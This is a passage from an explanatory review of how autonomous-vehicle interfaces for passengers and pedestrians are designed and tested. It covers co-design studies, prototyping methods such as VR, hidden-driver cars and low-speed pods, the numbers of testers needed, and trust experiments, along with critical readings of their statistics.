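| The pedestrian can cross | Projected zebra crossing | Projected arrow along the pedestrian's path | No change |

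A new group of 118 people watched videos of the bus from the pedestrian's point of view, in random order and with no explanation of the signals. They pressed a key as soon as they felt it was safe to cross, then filled in a short questionnaire about their experience of the design.

The most-proposed design scored higher than the benchmark on user experience, with a Hedges' g of 1.23. Hedges' g is a version of the standardised mean difference, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. About 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating for the most-proposed design would be higher than roughly 89% of the benchmark's ratings. They did not, so that percentage is only a guide, but the gap is clearly large.

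Although participants liked the most-proposed design much better than the benchmark, they pressed the key only slightly sooner with it (g = -0.23 for response time). The researchers take the quicker responses as a sign that participants understood the design faster. The average response to it was quicker than about 59% of the responses to the benchmark, where 50% would mean no difference. The choice of interface accounted for only about 1% of the variation in response times.

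The innovative design was not the easiest to understand, although the researchers had expected it to be. It beat the benchmark on user experience (g = 0.97) but not reliably on response time. The most-proposed design scored somewhat higher than the innovative one on user experience (g = 0.26), and their response times did not differ significantly. Adding an expert's judgement to the users' ideas therefore brought no detectable gain.

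The expert's ratings were also less reliable than the procedure suggests. The expert was one of the paper's authors, though unaware of the study's method and aims. When two outside experts later rated the same concepts, their scores correlated only weakly with the original ones (0.11 and 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Using either outside expert's ratings would have led to a different innovative design. The most-proposed design did not depend on these ratings, except that earlier feedback had influenced what participants drew.

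Cumbal and colleagues compared two designs that came from users with one that came from the literature, and had them judged by people who had not made any of them. The experiment tests the method of designing with users, but only in a limited way, because the researchers assembled the single benchmark themselves and it showed nothing new when the other two designs projected a crossing or an arrow. The bigger difference may be that the benchmark did not use green. One participant said that the blue lights did not make them feel safe and that they had waited until the bus braked. A professional designer could have chosen green lights and a zebra crossing without involving users, but the experiment did not include such a version.

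The evaluation was also narrow. It took place on video, with no danger and no other traffic to watch. The researchers tested only visual signals, although many participants had asked for sound, so the tested version of the most-proposed design did not fully match the proposals. They did not measure trust. The bus stopped in every video, so pressing the key sooner always counted as better. On a real street, a signal that encourages people to step out early is an improvement only if the vehicle reliably stops.

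### Do users only ask for the familiar?

Critics of user involvement object that people ask for what they already know. Cumbal and colleagues' results seem to support this, since 67 people who were free to design what they liked ended up with something close to a traffic light and a zebra crossing. But the method partly produced this preference for the familiar. The researchers had put lights and projections at the top of the tree of ideas before anyone drew anything, and every later participant saw them. They also point out that their counts favour early ideas, because those from the last round had hardly any time to catch on.

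In any case, the familiar design won. A pedestrian who meets an unknown vehicle has a second or two to interpret it and nobody to ask, so a signal that needs no learning has an advantage. Novelty benefits the designer more than the pedestrian. The objection does hold on cost. If users mainly confirm that green means go, a team could have saved money by consulting the traffic code instead.

Familiarity does not fully explain how people respond to human-like signals. Cumbal and colleagues' participants seldom proposed them, and the benchmark with the "eyes" did badly. In the French survey, however, the animated driver raised trust slightly more than conventional signs did. These results do not necessarily conflict. A driver who speaks and salutes is much easier to understand than a pair of moving circles, and a voice in the French videos explained what was happening, whereas Cumbal and colleagues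 left people to guess. Unfamiliar signals may do better once somebody has explained them.

A passenger has more time to learn than a pedestrian. Someone who takes a robotaxi twice a week can get used to a new kind of display, and the app can explain it before the first trip. Cabin designers therefore have less reason to stick to what people first ask for. They also have more to gain from involving the same passengers repeatedly, because a person who has used a display for a month may want something that nobody in a 17-minute session would think to draw.

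## Prototypes and repeated testing

Most designers who want to involve the same passengers repeatedly do not have a robotaxi for them to try, and the few who do cannot safely experiment with its displays in real traffic. Both groups therefore build prototypes, which range from a sketch of a screen to a car with a hidden driver.

Flohr and Wallach (2022) reviewed prototyping methods for passenger interfaces in *The Value of Context-Based Interface Prototyping for the Autonomous Vehicle Domain*. They argue that a prototype is most valuable when it serves its purpose as simply as possible. For example, a team that wants to know whether seated passengers can reach an emergency button needs only a seat and a button at the right distance.

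Simple prototypes can leave out the surroundings, which partly shape how people judge an interface. Flohr (2023), in *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that designers should place even early prototypes in a realistic physical and social context, such as a street moving past the window and a stranger in the next seat. One study in the thesis compares what passengers of shared AVs want to know about their fellow travellers by day and by night, a comparison that would be hard to make with a drawing of a screen on a desk.

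Roughly, the options are:

| Prototype | What it reproduces | What it loses | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or click-through screens | Wording, layout, order of steps | Movement, surroundings, any sense of risk | At the start, while changes cost almost nothing |
| Mock-up of the cabin | Size, reach, other passengers | Movement and traffic | Early, to place screens and handles |
| Video | Real streets and vehicles | Depth, and the chance to act | Early, or online with many people |
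| Virtual reality (VR) | Distance and speed, with a view all round | Real danger, fine detail | Before road tests, above all for risky situations |
| Driving simulator | Repeatable traffic and working controls | Real danger, much of the feel of the road | Before road tests, mostly for driver-supervised cars |
| Car with a hidden driver | Real roads, motion and weather | The way an AV drives | Later, when the design needs a real ride |
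| Low-speed pod | A real automated ride | Speed and ordinary traffic | Later, if the team can get one |

### From paper to virtual reality

A click-through mock-up is a set of linked screen images, where tapping one leads to the next. A team can draw an emergency screen in the morning, ask six people where they would tap to stop the car, and redraw it after lunch. But these tests may miss problems that appear under stress. The researcher in Deng and He's slow-moving robotaxi was panicking when she looked for a way to stop it, whereas someone viewing the same screen on paper in a quiet office might spot the phone icon at once.

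Cabin mock-ups can be almost as crude. Flohr and Wallach describe one made of tent canvas over metal poles, with ordinary chairs inside. Participants chose props, such as a laptop, a pushchair or a doll that stood in for a child, and acted out a journey they might really make. An actor then got in, playing a stranger sharing the ride. In another simulation, an actor seemed to make the ride more absorbing but also affected how comfortable people felt. This is arguably a good reason to include an actor, since real strangers have the same effect.

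Designers can add movement by filming a real drive and playing it around the seats. *Context-based interface prototyping and evaluation for (shared) autonomous vehicles* (Flohr, Janetzko and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple simulator of this kind for driverless public transport. Flohr and Wallach cite a team that already had a driving simulator but switched to filmed streets because its computer-generated world lacked detail. Participants who knew the streets gave better feedback.

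In VR, people can look around and judge how far away a car is. Stadler, Cornet and Frenkler (2019), in *Towards user acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, give the reasons for testing external interfaces this way: participants cannot be run over, they all meet the same car in the same conditions, and staging real traffic would take more time and money. The drawbacks are a narrower field of view, lower resolution and a less realistic street. Stadler and colleagues present their experiment as proof that VR is a good alternative to real-life tests, but they ran it in VR, so it cannot show that people would have crossed a real road in the same way.

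Simulations also make some people ill. Flohr and Wallach cite research in which women were more prone to simulator sickness and older people had worse symptoms. Hentati and colleagues note that young men already dominate tests of in-car interfaces, and samples will skew further towards them if women and older people drop out.

Driving simulators put a person at the controls of a simulated car. Researchers have used them since the early 1960s, and according to *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies* (2018), people's behaviour in them predicts real driving to a considerable degree. This supports using simulators to test a lane warning, but it does not show whether a robotaxi passenger will feel safe or find the right button.

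### Does the medium change the answer?

In *Context-Based Interface Prototyping*, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2021) tested how much people's opinions of an interface depend on the kind of prototype. They fitted strips of coloured light around the front window of a small autonomous vehicle to help riders recognise their car and to show what it was about to do. They filmed the vehicle on a university avenue with a 360-degree camera as it drove past, picked up a rider and stopped for a pedestrian. A 3D designer then rebuilt the scenes as computer graphics.

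The researchers divided 42 people into three groups of 14. The first group watched the film in a VR headset, the second watched the computer graphics in a headset, and the third watched the film on an ordinary monitor. After filling in questionnaires, everyone also saw the other two versions.

People felt more present in the scene with either headset version than with the monitor. Average trust in the vehicle was 4.98 out of 7 for the film in the headset, 4.64 for the graphics in the headset and 4.37 for the monitor, but these differences were not statistically significant. The medium may still affect trust. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is a little over half a standard deviation, and a study needs nearly 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

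In the interviews, one participant thought, when watching the film on the monitor, that the car could gently bump into an inattentive pedestrian without much harm. In the headset, the same person thought this was a bad idea. Thirteen people said the computer graphics felt like a game, and one of them spent the time studying the patterns on the trees.

Hoggenmueller and colleagues also asked why people trusted the vehicle. Twelve mentioned that it had stopped for other pedestrians and six mentioned its low speed, but only five gave the lights as the main reason. A trust score from a test of a light display may therefore mostly reflect the driving. To measure the effect of the lights, a team has to show the same drive with and without them. The experiment also can't show which version was closest to reality, because no participants watched the real vehicle on the avenue.

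### Cars with a hidden driver

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person does what participants believe the machine is doing. In a typical study car, passengers sit in the back behind a partition with a television showing a live view of the road ahead. The researchers tell them a cover story about what the car can do, and the hidden driver follows a fixed style, such as that of a professional limousine driver.

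*A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service* (2020) describes a week-long trial of a simulated robotaxi service, in which ten people could use an electric car with a hidden driver for everyday trips. The researchers filmed the 33 rides and interviewed participants before and after the week. The findings cover hailing, pick-up, travel and drop-off, the same four stages that Deng and He later used with riders of real robotaxis. Because participants were making real trips, the researchers could observe the whole service, including what happened before and after each ride. The sample is too small to establish how common any reaction was.

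Researchers can also hide the driver from people outside the car. For *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), an experimenter drove in a car-seat costume that covered the head and upper body, and held only the bottom of the steering wheel. Each participant cycled past the car eight times, and the driver's seat looked empty half of the time. In the first session, nobody told the cyclists that the car might drive itself. In the second, they knew, and called out whether there was a driver as soon as they could tell. This let the researchers compare what cyclists do unprompted with what they do when looking for a driver.

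The hidden person may provide only a voice. For *Lessons from Oz* (2019), a professional actor played a car's voice assistant with a slightly computer-like intonation, using a script that the team revised as the work went on. The actor had instructions to respond to every request and to avoid stock apologies. This is a good way to find out what people would like to ask a car, but a poor way to predict whether they will like the finished product, because the simulated assistant understood speech as well as a human does.

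The driving poses a similar problem, because a hidden human does not drive like a robotaxi or in exactly the same way twice. In *Toward Standardizing Wizard of Oz Driving Behavior*, Scheiter, Domes and colleagues (2021) point out that an experiment is valid and reliable only if the driver can consistently reproduce an automated style. Since people find this hard, Scheiter and colleagues advise giving drivers technical aids.

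It is easier to make a hidden driver behave consistently than to make them fail as a real autonomous car would. Human drivers rarely get stuck as the robotaxis in Deng and He's interviews did, so passengers in a hidden-driver car seldom need an explanation. A team might then drop a useful "why have we stopped?" screen because nobody looked at it. The driver can deliberately stop for no reason, but can only imitate failures that the team already knows about. Teams can now learn about these failures by riding in real robotaxis and write the driver's instructions from their notes. Testing in the robotaxi itself is harder for outsiders, who can't change its screens.

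Hidden-driver studies also depend on participants believing that the car is driving itself. Ergosign's *Prototyping for Autonomous Driving* reports that 73% of participants in the German design company's study believed this. Ergosign regards this as a success, but notes that the participants were unusually keen on technology, which may have affected their belief. The other 27% were rating a ride with a human driver. If the believers rated their trust in the car at 4 out of 7 on average, and the others, knowing that a person was driving, rated it at 6, the study would report an average of about 4.5, which describes neither group. Flohr and Wallach relay the advice that every such study should check whether participants believed the illusion and how similar the drives were.

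### Low-speed pods

Some teams can use vehicles that really drive themselves, usually slowly and in a closed area. These give the most realistic ride, but they are expensive, and people may feel safer because they know the area is closed or because a safety driver is sitting beside them. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, addressed the effect of a visible safety driver by reversing the Wizard of Oz method. They hid the human safety steward in a shuttle that was actually automated.

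Oliveira, Luton and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating How Interfaces Influence the User Interaction with Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, compared displays in a pod without pedals or a steering wheel. The pod ran inside a warehouse in Coventry, England, among projected shop fronts and partitions painted to look like brick. Twenty people each took three rides of about five minutes. On one ride they controlled the journey with a tablet fixed in the pod, on another with a phone, and both times a long overhead screen also showed journey information. On the third ride they had only the phone.

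During each ride, a researcher asked the passengers by radio to change the destination to a cinema, as if a friend had just called, and then to stop at a supermarket on the way. The pod drove itself, but operators behind a black mirror started and stopped it to match what the passengers tapped, and the moving map was an animation timed to fit the route.

The choice of display made no detectable difference to trust, ease of use or mental effort, but it affected how useful and satisfying people found the set-up. On a scale from −2 to 2, usefulness averaged 1.08 for the tablet with the overhead screen, 0.93 for the phone alone, and 0.64 for the phone with the overhead screen. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the phone scored higher alone because people valued it more when it was their only source of information.

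Interviews with 15 participants explain the preference for the tablet better than the scores do. Five did not want to hold their phones for the whole ride. Three worried about running out of battery, including one who imagined getting into a pod late at night with 3% left. Others said a shared screen saves one member of a group from answering everyone's questions. One person preferred the phone because other passengers could not see the destination on it.

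These details are useful to a designer, and a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed them. But the participants were office staff at a car manufacturer, 15 of the 20 were men, and no other traffic came near them. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the closed setting may have made the pod seem safer than it would on a street.

### One vehicle through its rounds

The methods are most useful in sequence. *Human Centred Design of First and Last Mile Mobility Vehicles* (Wasser, 2020) follows one concept, a driverless pod called MiCar for short trips to and from stations, through several rounds of testing. Much of the testing concerned seats, handrails and visibility, so the findings apply more to the cabin as a whole than to screens.

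Wasser reviewed the literature, identified eight factors that affect passengers' comfort, and used them to rate ten existing pods. This work led to a list of requirements and a first design. In questionnaires and focus groups, people then judged the outside of MiCar alongside five other vehicles. A pod's proportions, colours and "face" influenced how stable people thought it was and how they expected it to behave.

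Next, Wasser tested the interior using software that places digital human figures in a vehicle. The seats had the wrong height and depth, and the overhead handrail caused problems. Wasser went through several rounds of adjusting the design and retesting it.

Wasser then built a full-size physical mock-up and invited potential users, including older and visually impaired people, to try it. Their trials revealed needs that the software had not, and Wasser moved the handrails again and changed the shape of the seats. The physical test was necessary because a digital figure can show that a handrail is out of reach, but not whether a person can find it by touch.

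In the last round, Wasser combined the mock-up with virtual surroundings so that people could judge the daylight, lamps, materials, seating arrangement and view through the windows. Going from software to a physical model to a simulated ride kept costs down, because moving a rail on a computer takes minutes, much less time than moving a real one.

Wasser's rounds examined different features with different tools, so they do not measure how much the pod improved overall. The four rounds in which volunteers across Europe designed signals for pedestrians do not measure improvement either, because the final judges never saw the best designs from the first round. A team could measure it fairly easily by keeping its first version and having new riders try both that and the last version.

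### How many testers?

Software designers often say that five testers per round are enough. The rule comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, and that the team picks testers at random. One tester will miss the problem with a probability of 1 − *p*. All *n* testers will miss it with a probability of (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

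1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a problem that affects 31% of users, five testers all miss it with a probability of 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.16, so the team finds it 84% of the time. Rarer problems are much harder to catch:

| Share of users affected | Chance that five testers find it | Testers needed for an 84% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 18 |
| 1% | 5% | 183 |

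The rule of five assumes that a typical problem affects 31% of users, a figure that comes from tests of ordinary software. Even where that average is about right, the formula overestimates how many problems testers will find, because some problems affect more users than others. If half of an app's problems affect 50% of users each and the other half affect 5%, the average is 27.5%, and the formula predicts that five testers will find 80% of the problems. On average, they would find 97% of the common ones and 23% of the rare ones, or only 60% overall.

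For a robotaxi, rare problems can be the ones that matter most. Suppose the button for unlocking the door has no label that a screen reader can speak, and one rider in a hundred relies on a screen reader. Five testers from the general public will miss this problem 95% of the time. A blind tester who uses a screen reader will find it on the first attempt, because *p* is 100% for that group. The team therefore needs to recruit a few people from each group whose needs differ, rather than 183 testers, and to do so in every round, since a new version may shut out people who could use the old one.

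The same arithmetic applies to rare events. If a car stops without explanation on one trip in a hundred, five test rides have about a 5% chance of including such a stop. In a simulator or a hidden-driver car, the team can stage one on every ride. This is a strong reason to keep using prototypes even now that real robotaxis are available.

The formula ignores how serious a problem is. *SunWeb*, a paper on the internal website of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes a team that chose quick, informal tests and accepted that it would miss some problems because it was not developing "an aircraft cockpit or other interfaces with lives at stake". The same process would be reasonable for a robotaxi's music menu but not for its emergency controls, because in a service with thousands of rides a day, even a flaw that affects 1% of users would trap many people.

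### What repetition gains

A team can also spread its testers over several rounds. If a problem affects 10% of users and persists from one version to the next, three rounds of five testers have a 79% chance of exposing it, against 41% for one round. A single round of 15 testers would have the same chance as the three rounds, but the team would have no opportunity to test its solutions. *Conducting Iterative Usability Testing on a Web Site* notes that repeated tests also uncover cases where a recommended change has created a new problem.

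*Iterative user-interface design* (Nielsen, 1993) reports four case studies in which overall usability improved by a median of 165% from the first version to the last, and 38% per round of revision. The two figures are consistent if a project has about three rounds, since three successive gains of 38% compound to about 163%.

The gains are smaller on other measures. *The Value of Iterative Design* (Bailey, 2005) reports an earlier study by a different Bailey, in which programmers each built a system and improved it over three or four rounds. By the end, users completed 16% more tasks, and their times improved by 26%. According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, there were eight designers, and each revised a system after watching videos of three people using it. The gains are more impressive given how few users the designers watched in each round.

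Both sets of figures compare an interface with its own earlier version. They are good evidence that revising a design after tests improves it, but some of the improvement may come from the extra months of work rather than the tests. Researchers would need a second group of designers, who spent the same time revising without watching anyone use the interface, to find out how much. The figures also come from computer software, where a first draft may have more room for improvement than a car's interface built by an experienced team.

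The guide *Parallel and iterative design* recommends planning at least two redesigns, and preferably five to ten. One risk is that every version builds on the same first idea. If a team starts with a touchscreen, ten rounds of redesign will probably produce a very good touchscreen, but a physical button might have been better for passengers.

Nielsen and Faber describe an alternative called parallel design. Several designers start from the same general description of what the interface should do, and each sketches a version independently. The team then merges the best ideas into a single design, the first one it builds and tests. The main purpose is to save time by exploring the alternatives simultaneously.

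Parallel design would also be a good way to test human-centred design itself, because it already produces several independent designs from one brief. If only some of the designers worked with users, their designs could be compared with the others.

### Repeated testing in safety approval

Two EU-funded research projects, CERTAIN and AIGGREGATE, aim to make repeated user testing part of the approval process for vehicles with automated functions. CERTAIN assesses two interfaces inside the vehicle and one outside it for safety, trustworthiness, acceptability and comfort. It plans to set pass or fail criteria for each. AIGGREGATE applies a similar approach to artificial intelligence in connected vehicles, emphasising human oversight and explainable systems. Its researchers plan to show rough mock-ups during interviews to give people who have hardly ever used an automated system something concrete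 to discuss.

Both projects start from a set of 60 existing guidelines for car interfaces, many of them vague. Under one, information should arrive "not too late, not too early". Under another, the driver should get sufficient notice before the car hands back control. An inspector cannot check either guideline, and Hentati and colleagues note that what is too late for an older driver may be fine for a younger one.

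The rule that a lane-keeping system must announce its switch to stand-by within half a second is easy to check. An inspector can drive onto a road without markings, film the dashboard and count the frames, and any two inspectors should get the same result. But passing this test would show only that the message appears within half a second. Tests with older drivers are needed to find out whether that is quick enough for a 78-year-old, and whether that driver understands the message.

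Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, link CERTAIN's four criteria to things that researchers can measure. One is the mode confusion rate, the percentage of events in which a driver is wrong about which mode the car is in. If a driver misjudges three of 20 mode changes, the rate is 15%. Others include reaction times, how long drivers take their eyes off the road, and how often the car surprises them.

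Hentati and Moldovan do not specify what rate of mode confusion would be acceptable, so an inspector could not use the list to pass or fail a car. Many of the measures, including mode confusion, also assume a driver and so do not apply to robotaxi passengers. The list came from an online workshop with the project's partners, followed by two meetings with experts. Passengers might have added measures such as how long it takes to find out why the car has stopped.

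Regulators also have to decide whether to examine the finished interface or the way the manufacturer developed it. Hentati and colleagues warn that very detailed product criteria may push manufacturers towards generic solutions, while judging the process takes a lot of expertise and money. Judging the process also assumes that designing with users leads to better interfaces. Testing the finished product with a wide range of people does not require this assumption, and a good interface would pass however the manufacturer developed it.

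The CERTAIN project cannot yet help settle the matter. It had not begun to build or test its interfaces when Hentati and colleagues wrote, and Hentati and Moldovan's July 2026 paper sets out the measures but reports no user tests.

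## Controlled experiments on trust

Researchers usually run a controlled experiment to test a finished interface on a range of people. They vary one feature, such as a display of the pedestrians the car has detected, keep the rest of the ride the same, and compare how much people trust the vehicle with and without that feature. Either everyone tries every version, in an order that differs from person to person, or the researchers divide people into groups and each group tries only one.

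Many researchers measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "The autonomous pod is reliable", and five express distrust. The researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and add up all twelve for a total between 12 and 84. Someone who leans slightly towards trust on every statement scores 60.

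### Showing what the vehicle sees and plans

Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of system transparency on trust*, tested four displays in a pod in the Coventry warehouse where Oliveira's team had earlier compared tablets with phones. Twenty-five employees of a car manufacturer each rode alone four times, for about four minutes a ride. A plain display showed the weather, time, destination and expected arrival time. The other three also marked the people around the pod and showed its planned path as a yellow stripe. One was an animation of the pod seen from above, one laid the markings over live camera footage, and one laid them over the real scene, using a see-through screen in place of the windscreen. Cardboard figures stood along the route, and two researchers played a pedestrian who made the pod stop and a cyclist it had to swerve around.

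Trust averaged 60.4 before the ride. It averaged 64.0 after the ride with the animation, 64.9 with the camera footage and 66.0 with the windscreen display. Trust was not reliably higher after the ride with the plain display than before it. Only the windscreen display scored significantly higher than the plain one.

This advantage is less certain than it looks, because one score from before the rides and four from after them make ten possible pairs to compare. Even if no display had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. A common remedy is to require a p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance alone) below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The p-value for the windscreen against the plain display was 0.017, above this stricter threshold. Oliveira and colleagues made a correction of this kind when they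 analysed how people ranked the displays, but not when they analysed trust.

In the rankings, though, people put the animation first on average, just ahead of the windscreen, and the plain display last. Satisfaction scores hardly differed between the four. In interviews, ten people said that passengers might prefer to relax, work or look outside, and nine saw no need for the pod to flag every hazard. Some felt motion sick while watching the animation or the camera footage. The windscreen's picture was dark, and its markings lined up with the street only if passengers kept their heads still against a foam headrest.

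Ma, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user*, varied the amount of information instead. Thirty people sat in the driver's seat of a parked van and watched ten two-minute films of real driving on the wall in front of them. Ten had no display. Another ten had a tablet behind the steering wheel with icons for traffic signs and for what the car could see, such as a vehicle parked in its lane. The last ten also saw what the car was about to do, such as change lane. After every film they rated the twelve statements and eight more, which gives a range from 20 to 140. The averages per person work out as follows:

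| Display | All ten films | After the first film | After the last film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Signs and detected objects | 91.7 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| The same, plus the car's next move | 104.7 | 101.3 | 108.2 |

Showing what the car had detected made almost no difference, but the group that also saw the car's next move scored 13 points higher. Ma and colleagues suggest that the group shown only detected objects had the extra work of checking the icons against the street and gained little from it. They did not test a display of the next move alone, so the icons for detected objects may add nothing even when the next move is also shown.

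Ma and colleagues report that the 13-point difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test does not support that. Their test statistic for the first two groups, 40.5, is exactly the value that results from comparing one group's ten film totals with the other's. The test therefore treats the ten films as independent evidence and ignores how much the people in a group differ. The third group scored higher on every film, but that could also happen if it simply contained more trusting people. If people's scores varied about as much as in the pod experiment, a 13-point gap between two groups of ten would be of borderline significance. The finding is plausible but needs testing in a larger sample.

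### How much to explain, and when

In *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, researchers at Queensland University of Technology reviewed 59 articles and concluded that explanations work better if they give the reasoning behind a car's action than if they only describe it. They recommend explaining before the car acts, though the best moment is still unclear. They favour pictures alone unless sound and pictures would each add something distinct.

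The advice to give reasons seems to conflict with the simulator result, in which icons for a parked car or a give-way sign, which are in effect reasons to slow down, did not increase trust. Ma and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with spoken messages, where "Obstacle ahead" led to more trust than "Car is braking" or the two together. They suspect that the results differ because one experiment used speech and the other used pictures. A simpler explanation may be that a spoken "Obstacle ahead" comes just as the car brakes, so a listener connects the two, whereas a viewer looking at a screen that always shows icons has to work out which one matters.

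Passengers in a robotaxi or driverless shuttle probably most need an explanation when the vehicle makes an unplanned stop. German rules require an automated vehicle that meets a problem it cannot resolve to stop and wait for a remote operator, even if the problem is only leaves on the road. Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl studied how to tell passengers about such stops in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles* (2024). They varied whether the screen showed what the vehicle detected and whether it explained the decision and the remote operator's part in it. Their employer, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports in *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025) that both kinds of information improved understanding and made passengers find the vehicle more predictable and trust it more. The screens stayed equally easy to use, though there were signs that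 the fullest version could overload people. According to DLR, researchers still have to repeat the work in simulators or real vehicles.

*Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles* (Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues, 2026) reports two user tests, neither of them strictly an experiment. The researchers showed mock-up screens to 66 people online, then drove twelve employees of a Spanish research centre around a closed track in a shuttle that an operator steered by joystick. Online, 61 of the 66 wanted to know the reason for a detour. For an emergency manoeuvre, most wanted a short voice message, an icon or a few words, and several pointed out that such a manoeuvre is over before anyone could finish an explanation. The flashing red screen that told people to leave the shuttle alarmed participants in both tests.

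About two thirds of the online group did not want the screen to show where other passengers would get off, even anonymously. Men felt more secure than women did if others knew when they boarded and left (3.1 against 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5). Displays may therefore need to limit information about passengers even when they show a lot about the car.

In the online survey, 46 people said that a view of what the shuttle detects increased their trust. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody rated a shuttle without the view. People were judging the screen's effect on themselves, and most will say yes to a feature that looks helpful. How much detail to show is still an open question, which Peintner, Manger and colleagues took up in *Balancing transparency and control* (2025). The answer may well depend on the situation, since in Tanevska and colleagues' experiment a detailed interface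 helped mainly after the car had done something odd.

### A button for the passenger

Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, described the plan of a German project that aimed to raise trust in several ways, including by giving people a feeling of control. They cited research in which people trusted automation more if they could overrule it, even if they never did. But a passenger who has not been watching the road and suddenly takes over may cause an accident. The project therefore aimed to let people influence the car indirectly, without driving it.

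In the master's thesis *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti (2025) used virtual reality to study trust. Thirty-six people rode through a simulated city in a car that sometimes met a blocked lane. On the first drive they could only watch. On the second they had two buttons, one that asked the car to be more careful and one that overrode it, making it stop if it was moving or carry on if it was stopping. On the third they kept the buttons and the car also explained its actions, in text for half of them and by voice for the others.

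Of the 36 people, 32 said the last drive was the least uncomfortable. Buttons without explanations were less popular. 24 people preferred them to having neither, and the other 12 preferred having neither. But everyone took the drives in the same order, so people had had the most practice by the last one. On the second drive, Avgousti had told people to press the buttons as often as they could, and pressing them too much could cause a minor collision, which may have led some people to rate the buttons lower.

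Avgousti measured trust only once, after the last drive, when everybody had buttons. The thesis nevertheless reports that the buttons increased trust among the people who liked them. Those 17 people rated their trust at 5.0 out of 7 on average, against 4.4 for the other 19. But people who are at ease with machines would probably like the buttons and trust the car even if the buttons had no effect on trust. Those who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with automation did trust the car more (a correlation of 0.48). Testing whether the buttons build trust would require a group that rode without them and rated the same drive.

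Avgousti randomly assigned people to voice or text, which made the comparison fair. Voice scored a quarter of a point higher, but the margin of error ran from 0.4 lower to 0.9 higher, so the sample was too small to show which is better.

The buttons gave Avgousti a record of what people did as well as what they said. People with higher trust scores pressed the buttons slightly less often, with a correlation of about −0.28 in both groups. With only 18 people in each group, this could be chance. Even if the correlation is real, trust scores would explain only about 8% of the variation in pressing, so a questionnaire may be a poor guide to whether someone will intervene.

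There is still a case for an emergency control in a robotaxi, because the researcher who panicked in the slow-moving car needed to stop it, whether or not a visible button would have raised her trust score.

### Voices, faces and caring cars

The EMMI project also planned an "empathic" agent, one that behaves in a caring way. Cameras would follow the user's gaze and facial expression, software would use these to estimate how much the person trusted the car, and an animated character would respond when trust changed. Oetermann and colleagues had reasons for optimism in 2022, as earlier studies had found that people respond to virtual characters with emotions similar to those they have towards humans, and that adding such a character could raise trust in an intelligent system.

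Research on artificial agents in general partly supports these experimental findings. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, by Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust.

For vehicles, the hope has mostly not held up. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* pooled 70 results from 66 articles, with 5,903 participants in all. Because the studies used different questionnaires, it converted each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

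The overall SMD was 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. Voices and other human-like sounds did better, at 0.30, and human-like visual features did worse, at −0.48. It is easier to judge these figures on the 12-to-84 questionnaire, where the standard deviation in the pod experiments was typically about 9 points:

| Human-like features | SMD | Effect on a 12-to-84 trust score | People without the feature who trust less than the average person with it |
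|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | +0.4 points | 52% |
| Sound | 0.30 | +2.7 points | 62% |
| Visual | −0.48 | −4.3 points | 32% |

The figures in the last column are calculated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. On that assumption, human-like features as a whole change a passenger's trust by less than half a point. A voice raises trust slightly, and a face or something like it lowers trust moderately.

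The average effect is near zero, but the contrast between sound and pictures suggests that some designs work while others backfire. This does not prove that a voice works better than a face, because mostly different researchers tested them on different people in different cars. Besides sounding human, a voice delivers information while the passenger is looking elsewhere, whereas a face on a screen often delivers none. This would fit the results for pedestrians, where a display with moving "eyes" did badly, while an animated driver who spoke did slightly better than conventional signs. The degree of human likeness made no significant difference. Human-like features seemed to matter more for trust the older the participants were.

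The gap between vehicles and other artificial agents may come from the evidence people have for judging them. Someone chatting with an unfamiliar program has little to judge it by except its manner, while a passenger can feel how the car brakes.

Some researchers now study how a car speaks rather than whether it speaks. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, gave 270 people online either no explanation, a factual one or an emotionally worded one as a car followed another vehicle, changed lanes or braked hard. They see value in the emotional wording. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* describes a test in which 84 people were divided into four groups, with a car agent that called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. The researchers expected each habit to help alone but the combination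 to put people off. Drivers who got both were more likely to think the car could feel, which the researchers link to unease about machines that seem to have a mind. A robotaxi that addressed a passenger by name and expressed distress about a delay would risk causing that unease for no practical gain.

### Trust that comes with riding

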